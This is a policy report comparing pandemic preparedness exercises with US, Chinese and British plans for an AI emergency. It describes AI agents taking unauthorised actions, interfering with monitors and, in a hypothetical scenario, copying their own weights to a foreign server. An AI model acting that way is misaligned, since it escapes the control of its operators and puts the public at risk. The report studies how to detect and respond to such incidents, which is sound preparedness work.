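Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise that Johns Hopkins University and three other organisations held at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001. Former officials played members of the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Their three meetings covered two weeks of an imaginary smallpox attack. By the last meeting, the disease had reached 25 states, and the 12 million available doses of vaccine were nearly gone.

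O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who helped run the exercise, reported its lessons in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). Leaders didn't know the basic facts about the disease, had too little vaccine to choose freely between strategies, and disagreed over whether states or the federal government should control movement. Critics replied that the designers had assumed an unusually fast spread, which made failure almost certain. That objection applies more to the casualty figures than to the finding about vaccine. After the anthrax letters, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population.

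In October 2016, Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of its response to an influenza pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) says more than 950 people took part, from 13 UK government departments, the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments, the health service, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. Most worked from their usual workplaces and contacted one another by telephone and email, while ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. In the scenario, the influenza infected up to half the population and could kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people.

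The report judged that the command structure was sound but that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Other arrangements existed only in the memories of staff who had worked on the 2009 pandemic. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them.

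The government did not publish the report until October 2020, and Peters reported in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* that its lessons had been kept secret from local government. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released a government paper that matched the report's 22 detailed lessons to later work. The inquiry heard that officials had fully dealt with only eight of them when Covid-19 struck, partly because staff had been diverted to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

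The US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise ran from January to August 2019 and ended with a four-day live simulation. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the organisers projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. In March 2020, the New York Times published a draft report on the exercise, dated October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed US case of Covid-19. According to the draft, participants were unsure whether the health department or FEMA was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and the country could not manufacture enough protective equipment or medicine.

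### What happened to the plans in 2020

The UK Covid-19 inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planning had concentrated on influenza, and the only national pandemic strategy, from 2011, was outdated and hard to adapt. Ministers virtually abandoned it when they first had to use it. The report also found that the bodies responsible for planning were "labyrinthine" and that advisers were prone to groupthink.

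Choosing the wrong disease did harm because officials had built their plan around it. They expected to treat the sick and keep services running until a vaccine arrived, rather than to stop the spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) says that Britain had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. Cygnus could hardly have exposed that gap. It examined how Britain would cope with mass illness, but it began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, with vaccine already on order, and so skipped the weeks when officials might have contained the disease.

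Slow decisions also led to deaths. In its second report, in November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. A pandemic strategy could not have made ministers act a week sooner.

In the United States, officials had a suitable plan but seem not to have used it. Politico published the plan in March 2020 and reported that members of the Trump administration had known about it since 2017. An official told Politico that it was dated and that later biodefence policies had superseded it. In 2018, the administration merged the National Security Council's global health security team into a larger unit. Tim Morrison, who ran the new unit, argued that the merger made the staff more effective, while former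 members of the team said it removed the people whose job was to raise the alarm.

The playbook would have prompted officials to ask some questions earlier. The health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, but the White House did not ask Congress for emergency money until 24 February. But even following the playbook perfectly would not have filled the stockpile, because officials needed to buy the masks years earlier.

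### Did better-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

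The WHO later estimated that in 2020 and 2021 the United States had about 140 more deaths per 100,000 people a year than normal, and Britain about 109. New Zealand, which came 35th in the index, had fewer deaths than normal. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken, Chin and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the index predicted the burden of Covid-19, "but in the opposite direction".

That early result is hard to interpret. Rich countries score well on the index, and they also have older populations, more international travellers and better records of how people die. Each of these would raise their recorded death rate even if preparation helped.

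*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a much larger study by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for several of these differences. Age alone explained about 47% of the variation in how many infected people died. Scores on preparedness indexes, including this one, still had no meaningful link with infection or death rates. Trust had a clearer link. The researchers estimated that infections worldwide would have been about 13% lower if people everywhere had trusted their governments as much as people in high-trust countries do, and about 40% lower with similar trust in one another. These are correlations, and low trust may partly reflect poor government.

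Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (2023). They used estimates of all excess deaths, to allow for poor records, and compared each country's deaths with the number its age structure would predict. With these corrections, countries that scored higher on the index had lower death rates. Some members of the team had helped to create the index, which is a reason for caution, but their corrections were reasonable.

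The disagreement is partly about what the index measures. Countries get credit for laboratories, laws and published plans, but the index doesn't measure whether a president will use them. The overall US ranking also hid weaknesses that the index had recorded, such as 175th place for access to health care. Taken together, these studies suggest that a country's total score was a poor predictor of how it would fare, and that the effect of preparation was too small or too uneven to detect reliably.

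### What exists in 2026

The select agent rules and the 2023 annex remain the basis of the US system. FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* filled one of the annex's gaps in February 2025. Several of the organisations involved in the plans have since changed or no longer exist.

- **White House.** In 2022, Congress created a permanent Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The second Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025, and Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned that July.
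- **Health department.** In March 2025 it announced a cut from 82,000 to 62,000 staff and a plan to move its preparedness office into the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The annex relies on the head of that office to decide when a federal response begins.
- **Work abroad.** The administration closed USAID in July 2025, although the playbook relies on it throughout. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.
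- **Research rules.** In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federally funded research that could make pathogens more dangerous, until officials wrote a new policy. He gave them 120 days to replace rules that were due to take effect the next day. They missed the deadline.

Some of this work may continue under other names, and classified biodefence plans would not be public. Even so, a plan that assigns tasks to a closed agency needs to be rewritten.

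Britain has moved towards rehearsing more for pandemics. Baroness Hallett's Covid-19 inquiry recommended holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and publishing the results. The government ran a large one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

### Scoring the system

When Covid-19 arrived, the United States had all six elements of a contingency plan on paper. The table compares them with what happened in the first months of the pandemic.

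| Element | On paper in January 2020 | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Warning signs for each stage of an outbreak | Public health emergency on 31 January; national emergency on 13 March |
| Named lead | The health department | The health secretary, then the vice president, with FEMA running operations from 19 March |
| Legal authority | Federal emergency laws and broad state powers | Officials used both, but states acted at different times |
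| Means to act | A national stockpile and public laboratories | Too few masks, and faulty early test kits from the CDC |
| Lines of communication | Alert networks and a single federal spokesperson | The president and health officials contradicted one another |
| Rehearsal | Crimson Contagion, five months earlier | Many of the same faults appeared again |

Legal authority held up best, and the means to act held up worst. Rehearsal had mixed results because the Crimson Contagion exercise exposed the right problems, but nobody fixed them in time. Laboratory controls do better on the checklist because they include a clear duty to report and named regulators who can suspend a laboratory's work, but they cover only a small part of the danger.

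Nobody can rerun 2020 without pandemic plans, so Covid-19 can't prove that the plans were useless. Nor can anyone verify the claim in *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's earlier recommendations would have greatly helped to keep Covid-19 from becoming a pandemic. Individual preparations are easier to judge. After Cygnus, British officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic. The draft was still useful against a different disease in March 2020, when officials adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week.

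South Korea offers the best evidence that preparation can work. After it handled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, badly in 2015, it changed its laws so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019, its disease control agency held a tabletop exercise about a family who return from China with an unknown pneumonia. Reuters reported that when COVID-19 arrived weeks later, the agency used the testing method it had worked out in the exercise. Regulators approved the first commercial test on 4 February 2020, and South Korea kept deaths low that year without a national lockdown. Officials and the public also knew from 2015 how much harm a slow response could do, which probably helped as much as the exercise did.

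## What plans does the United States have for an AI crisis?

The United States has published no plan specifically for a frontier AI emergency. The closest is a 2016 plan for cyberattacks, and officials have recently started adding AI to related guidance. Several laws, a voluntary accord and a new task force deal with other parts of the problem. The table shows which of the six elements each would supply in an AI crisis.

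| Document | What it requires or asks for | Whom it binds | Elements it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan (2016, draft update 2024) | Agencies coordinate their response to serious cyber incidents | Federal agencies | Trigger, leads and lines of communication, for cyber incidents only |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) | Officials assess catastrophic risks, write a strategy to protect civilians and rehearse it | Homeland Security Department and FEMA | None itself, but a duty to plan and rehearse |
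| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Agencies add AI to existing guidance on incidents | Federal agencies, as White House policy | None directly |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | AI companies accept internal controls and outside audits | Nobody legally | None |
| Guidance on AI control incidents (October 2026) | AI companies prepare for incidents, stop them and report them | Nobody | Trigger, means, communication and rehearsal, inside companies |
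| Charter of the Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Officials report to the president within 120 days | The task force | Possibly a named lead |
| California and New York reporting laws | Developers report serious incidents | Large AI developers | Communication, with state officials |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Companies may share data on cyber threats without being sued for it | Nobody, since sharing is voluntary | Legal protection for communication |

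### The cyber plan

The cyber plan carries out a directive that President Obama issued in 2016 on how federal agencies should work together during cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps companies defend theirs, has drafted a replacement, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024). Public comment closed on 14 February 2025. Matthews still described the update as a draft in a November 2026 Newsweek article, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, so CISA has probably not finished it.

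Officials rate each incident on a scale from 0 to 5. The descriptions below follow Matthews, and the last column follows the draft.

| Level | Meaning | What it starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Nothing under the plan |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Nothing under the plan |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | The plan begins to apply, and agencies may use parts of it |
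| 3, orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy | A "significant" incident, which normally brings the whole plan into use |
| 4, red | Severe, with significant consequences likely | The same |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, stable government or American lives | The same |

Two groups then manage the response. The Cyber Response Group, run by the president's staff, sets policy, settles disputes between agencies and plans what to tell the public. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group handles operations. CISA leads efforts to help victims, the Justice Department and the FBI lead the investigation, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence work. Agencies have used this arrangement in real incidents, forming coordination groups after the SolarWinds hack in 2020 and the attacks on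 Microsoft Exchange servers in 2021.

This is the most complete plan the government could use in an AI crisis, but it fits some crises much better than others. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the theft would clearly count as a cyber incident, and the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies would know their roles. If a model helped somebody make a pathogen, the plan would cover only the part of the emergency that took place on computers. CISA leaves the physical consequences to other plans, such as FEMA's.

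The draft also creates no power to give companies orders. It is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government, and the government normally leaves a private company to manage its own recovery from an incident. CISA describes the plan as a flexible framework, not a step-by-step procedure.

The trigger for a response is also a problem, because officials rate a cyber incident largely by its consequences, and an escaped model might do nothing noticeable for weeks. They could reasonably rate it level 1 or 2 while it was easiest to stop. A list of warning signs like the one nuclear operators use would avoid this problem. For AI, the list might include a model copying its weights or disabling its monitors, even if no harm had followed.

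The government also has less capacity to carry out the plan. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would fold the centre the draft relies on for cyber intelligence into other parts of her office.

### A legal duty to plan for catastrophes

Congress has told the executive branch to prepare for disasters that threaten civilisation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to assess such risks. The law's examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid strikes and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies. RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024. It covers six hazards, including AI.

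The act also orders officials to add an annex to the government's main emergency plans. The annex must include a strategy for keeping the population safe after a catastrophe, which officials must then test in a national exercise. It is unclear whether FEMA has written the annex. The nuclear and biological annexes from 2023 are older than the assessment and do not meet this requirement.

Even a finished annex would help with only part of an AI crisis. Congress asked for a strategy to meet people's basic needs, coordinate with states and charities, and arrange relief from allies. Those preparations would matter a great deal if an AI-assisted attack shut down the power grid, but they would not help officials find and shut down a runaway model.

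### Adding AI to cyber guidance

US officials first treated AI systems mainly as possible targets of cyberattacks. In June 2024, CISA brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a tabletop exercise. According to SecurityWeek, it dealt with incidents that threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, connected systems, or the information they held. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, the playbook includes a voluntary checklist of what to report, from first detection to technical analysis.

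The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for building AI into "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" in both government and business, as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was to work with industry on standards and response frameworks, and CISA was to revise the playbooks that civilian agencies follow in a cyber incident. The White House therefore asked officials to adapt existing cyber plans rather than write a separate AI plan.

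NIST began with a workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 400 people. Participants doubted that ordinary cyber procedures would be enough for AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Defenders often contain an attack by disconnecting one infected machine, but an AI agent may be working through many tools and accounts at once. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what it did, because the same model can behave differently under similar conditions.

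NIST now plans to revise its main incident-response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible second part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm. Much of NIST's work under the Action Plan is therefore still in preparation.

The main finished document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service. The title uses "super intelligence" because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains that agencies must now use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. The term doesn't limit the guidance to systems smarter than people.

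The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with an AI system. An agent could cause one by making unauthorised payments, without hacking anything.

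The ten practices run from preparation to reporting.

1. Build technical controls, such as limits on what agents can reach and a fast way to stop them.
2. Prepare staff through drills, agreed warning signs and outside audits.
3. Monitor agents for unexpected activity.
4. Test the monitors and keep agents from interfering with them.
5. Preserve evidence, including logs and model weights.
6. Shut down the activity, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials they obtained.
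7. Verify that containment works before restarting.
8. Tell the organisations affected.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information with the public.

Some of the advice is very practical, and a company that followed all of it would have a respectable contingency plan of its own. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit security flaws, and to watch especially closely any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says developers should also replay an incident to check that their new controls would have caught it.

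But all ten practices are tasks for companies, and none is compulsory. Companies choose their own warning signs and severity scores, so two companies could rate the same escape differently. The agencies list a scoring system among the areas for future work. The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care, which could give them some force in lawsuits and insurance contracts. That would encourage companies to prepare, but lawsuits usually come long after the emergency.

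TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, criticises NIST's guidance for neglecting the organisations that agents attack. He counts about 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, roughly half of which reached an outside party. None of these outside parties was training or testing an AI agent at the time, so the guidance was not mainly written for them. His firm sells security services, but the objection is sound. If an escaped agent enters a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to know whom to call, and advice written for AI developers will not help it much.

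### The Super Intelligence Force and the Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. These measures may make an emergency less likely, but they don't give federal officials a way to respond once one has begun.

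Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

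The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to deliver its report, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, which drew on Reuters. The report is therefore due on about 12 February 2027. Cybernews, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the charter requires members to assess the risks of AI, review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities".

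The tasks published so far are those of a study group. Clayton has the rank and contacts to take charge in a crisis, and the president might well call him first. But the cyber plan assigns the response to other people, and nobody has published a rule for when he would take over.

In November, the group discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-driven cyberattacks. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also considered how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal trouble. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the group did not say whether new rules would follow, and the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting requirements.

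### Who has to report, and how soon

Two states have moved ahead of the federal government on incident reporting. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

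Under California's narrow definition, stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or is hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that got through an existing gap in the company's security without deceiving or injuring anyone might not count.

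Members of Congress have proposed federal reporting duties for AI developers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, several of them from the Institute for Progress think tank, describe two bills from the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only inside the company. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover internal models, including any that showed, unprompted, that they could materially speed up AI research. Neither bill had become law when the recommendations were made that autumn.

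Congress has struggled even to keep an older and less controversial law in force. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they monitor their networks for threats and share what they find with one another or the government. Without it, some of that monitoring could break wiretapping and surveillance laws. The act was due to expire in September 2025 and has lapsed twice since, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a post on a small blog about the federal government. In September, DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported the most recent extension, which runs only to 11 December 2026.

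The House has voted to renew the 2015 cyber information-sharing law until 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* says 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision. A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). As of 23 November, the law was still due to lapse in 18 days.

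After a lapse, a company could still call CISA about an escaped model, but its lawyers would have a reason to check first what it could safely share. In an emergency, that check could delay the call by hours.

### A model copies itself out of a company

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday in December 2026, an engineer at a Californian AI company finds that an agent has copied its own weights to a server abroad without being told to. The logs show which hosting firm owns the server, but not whether the agent has made other copies. As far as anyone can tell, no one has been harmed.

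If the company follows the October guidance, it stops the agent, pauses similar ones, cancels their credentials and saves the logs. These steps protect the company's own machines but leave the copy running on the foreign server.

The company may have no legal duty to tell anyone. Nobody has died, so California's law applies only if the agent deceived the company in the way the law describes, and even then the company would usually have 15 days to report. The New York law is not yet in force. Under the guidance, the company would volunteer a report to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA after meeting any legal duties. It could do so within the hour, but in one of the summer's cases OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to a TechRadar article.

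Suppose the company does call Washington at once. Somebody there would have to recognise that the call is urgent and pass it to the officials who run the cyber plan. They would probably accept that this was a cyber incident, because the confidentiality of the weights is at stake. They would then have to rate the severity of an event that has not yet caused any visible damage. If they rated it level 3, the coordination group would probably meet, the FBI would investigate and CISA would offer the company technical help.

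The foreign server is still running. Somebody must persuade the hosting firm to switch it off, or ask the firm's government to force it to. The FBI has staff in many embassies and could try, but none of the published documents assigns anyone the task. The table covers the case from start to finish.

| Task | Who has it | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent inside the company | The company | The guidance is voluntary |
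| Tell the federal government | The company | No general federal deadline for AI incidents |
| Recognise the danger and raise the alarm | Whoever receives the report | No published AI trigger |
| Rate the incident | Federal agencies and the Cyber Response Group | The scale relies on consequences |
| Investigate | The FBI | There may be no human suspect |
| **Switch off the copy abroad** | **No one** | The hosting firm or its government may refuse |
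| **Lead the search for further copies** | **No one by name** | Several agencies could each expect another to do it |
| Warn other developers and likely targets | The company and CISA | Legal protection may have lapsed |
| **Order the company to keep similar models switched off** | **No one** | The company decides when to restart |
| Tell the public | The Cyber Response Group, if the plan is in use | The company may speak first |

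Some of this would be easier if a foreign intelligence service had tricked the agent into copying itself. The October guidance would not class that event mainly as a control incident, because the agent would have been following an adversary's instructions. The FBI would have a human opponent to pursue, and the intelligence agencies would have an obvious reason to help. But responders might not know in the first hours which kind of incident they face, so a plan would need to work for both.

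In a real emergency, officials would make calls and improvise wherever the table has an empty box. With a cooperative company and a helpful foreign government, they might settle the matter within hours. The intelligence agencies may also have secret procedures for finding stolen model weights, though a complete secret plan is less likely because it would depend on so many outsiders.

### Are existing powers enough?

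The administration argues that companies should answer for their products and that the government can supervise them without slowing them down. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said in October about AI systems that hack websites, according to MeriTalk. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and to receive prompt, complete reports from AI companies. He said mandatory reporting was under consideration. As an example, he said that when Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department, officials told the company to help those affected, repair their systems and prevent a repeat.

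Many in the administration share his concern about speed and fear losing the US lead to China. Trump has been less interested in the danger, and in September he dismissed warnings about AI as "a hoax".

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI emergencies, argues that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. If Congress passed a 24-hour reporting rule, officials in the traced case would hear about the copy sooner but still would not know who should get it switched off.

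*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) is a paper by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that shares the administration's dislike of heavy regulation. It calls the AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but "a high-level blueprint", with open questions about who has the authority to carry it out. It recommends contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, regular tabletop exercises with companies, and a single agency to lead on AI risks. The October guidance and the new task force have met some of its requests for coordination, but no scenario plans are public.

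CNAS also offers people who worry about slowing the AI industry a reason to support planning. It warns that a badly handled AI disaster could provoke a backlash like the one that followed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which nuclear power stagnated for decades. Fist and colleagues also fear that a political reaction to AI could produce crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Neither group can show that planning would prevent such a reaction.

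Clayton's side has a better case on legal powers than its critics sometimes admit. FEMA's nuclear annex also relies entirely on existing laws, and officials could write an equivalent for AI without waiting for Congress. In doing so, they might learn whether current law lets anyone order a company to stop a model, which would be more useful to know before an emergency than during one.

The Super Intelligence Force is well placed to do that work before its February deadline. It is chartered to make recommendations on the federal response, and its leaders include the heads of two of the agencies concerned. But the November meeting was mostly about persuading companies to report.

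## What plans do other governments have?

China has gone further on paper than the United States. In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a general emergency plan that includes AI security among the dangers officials should watch for. The plan doesn't set out what anyone should do if an AI system causes an emergency, so *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an opinion article in The Strategist, is too generous in calling China the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. Britain, the European Union and Australia have published no AI emergency plan either. They would probably fall back on their arrangements for cyberattacks, as the United States would.

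### China's emergency plan

The Chinese plan covers every kind of emergency, divided into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. It governs the central leadership's response to the gravest emergencies and guides the response to the rest. Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed the full list, in which accidents include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, as well as fires and nuclear accidents. AI is not on the list, but the plan mentions it elsewhere among dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention", as translated in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

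Chinese officials must therefore watch for AI dangers, but would have to treat an AI emergency as another kind of emergency. Stolen weights would be a cybersecurity incident, and an outbreak that someone caused with AI's help would be a public health emergency. The plan allows for such overlaps and requires officials to handle connected emergencies together. It also leaves most emergencies to the local government where they happen, which makes sense for a flood. But a model's developer may be in Hangzhou, its data centre in Inner Mongolia and its users across the country, and no public document specifies which local government would take charge.

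The plan works alongside the Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*), which China's National People's Congress revised in June 2024. Article 3 sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four grades, from "ordinary" to "especially major". The State Council, or a department it chooses, sets the criteria for each grade. China has not published national criteria for AI emergencies, so outsiders can't tell what would bring in the central leadership.

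The plan may contain more than the published text, which Xinhua, the state news agency, introduces as the plan's "main contents" in *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. Chinese ministries also write detailed plans for particular hazards and don't always publish them.

### TC260's guide for companies

In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, adopted a more detailed guide to handling security incidents in generative AI services. It is for companies that provide these services and others involved in an incident, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The guide sorts incidents into ten types, including data leaks, cyberattacks and harmful content, and four levels of severity. The level depends partly on the importance of the affected service and data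 and on the size of the business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

TC260 organised its advice around the four phases of the Emergency Response Law. The table lists that advice alongside some of the further measures that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes.

| Phase | TC260's advice to companies | Proposed additions |
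|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparation | Prepare before an emergency | Safety measures tied to levels of dangerous capability; direct channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and warning | Watch continuously, with automatic checks on what users ask and what the model answers | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; a watch by data centres for models that copy themselves |
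| Response and rescue | Act quickly | Suspension of public and internal access to a critically dangerous model |
| Rebuilding | Review the response | Investigations that don't assign blame; regular tabletop exercises |

The severity levels, like the American ones, would probably understate the danger of an escaped model that had not yet done any visible harm.

The guide is also only advice. Regulators have firmer control over which models reach the public. Since August 2023, companies whose models could influence public opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment before launch. Under a national standard from April 2025, companies should also have a plan for managing security emergencies. But the registration rules cover services offered to the public, whereas the dangerous model in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario is still inside the company.

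China has stricter reporting rules. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. If the company whose model copied itself at 2 a.m. had been Chinese rather than Californian, and the escape had counted as a serious cybersecurity incident, officials should have heard about it by 6 a.m.

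### What analysts find missing in China

The main gaps concern the most dangerous models. The 2025 standard requires companies to test for 31 risks in areas such as illegal content, discrimination and unreliable service, but not to test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or could escape control. TC260 had raised some of these dangers in a February 2024 draft, which mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological weapons.

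No Chinese regulation sets a level of capability at which a company must stop work and notify the government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed a voluntary framework in which a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs extra protection, and one that crosses a "red line" may have to stay unreleased. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks with their own thresholds. None has done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, but neither have five of the other 17 companies that made the promise.

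The paper compares its proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Thresholds would make an emergency less likely and could provide the missing trigger for a response, but they wouldn't make anyone responsible for finding an escaped model. Drills might expose that gap, but there appears to be no public record of Chinese authorities rehearsing an escape.

China's response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download, gives some idea of how its regulators behave in practice. In early 2026, the agent spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cyber emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database and an industry alliance also published warnings. Regulators then restricted OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government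 agencies. They moved fast, but limiting the use of a risky product is much easier than tracking down copies of a model that somebody wants to hide. The public record also leaves it unclear whether anyone was in overall charge.

### Britain

British emergency planning starts from the National Risk Register, which lists emergencies the government considers plausible and gives departments a reasonable worst case to plan around for each. The register includes cyberattacks and pandemics, so Britain has plans for some of the harm AI could do. The government has treated AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over years. The 2023 register gave disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of AI's risks. Since July 2025, the government has covered chronic risks in a separate analysis.

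This classification makes it harder to estimate what a response would require. A department can work out how many boats and beds it would need at the peak of a severe flood, but it can't do this for a chronic risk, which has no clear peak. However, the register is only the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which could include a sudden AI emergency.

In a crisis, one department normally leads, and COBR steps in if the problem is too big for that department. The Cabinet Office decides who leads when it isn't obvious. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, rates cyberattacks in six categories, the most serious of which brings in COBR. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for AI policy, so it would be the natural choice to lead on an escaped model, but no public document appears to give it that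 job. If the model had disrupted hospitals, the health department and the cyber centre would also have good claims to lead.

The science department also contains the AI Security Institute, which had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to the World Internet Conference. Few governments have a comparable team. In an emergency, the institute's staff could explain to ministers what a model can do. But the institute isn't a regulator. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't make a company report an incident or switch off a model.

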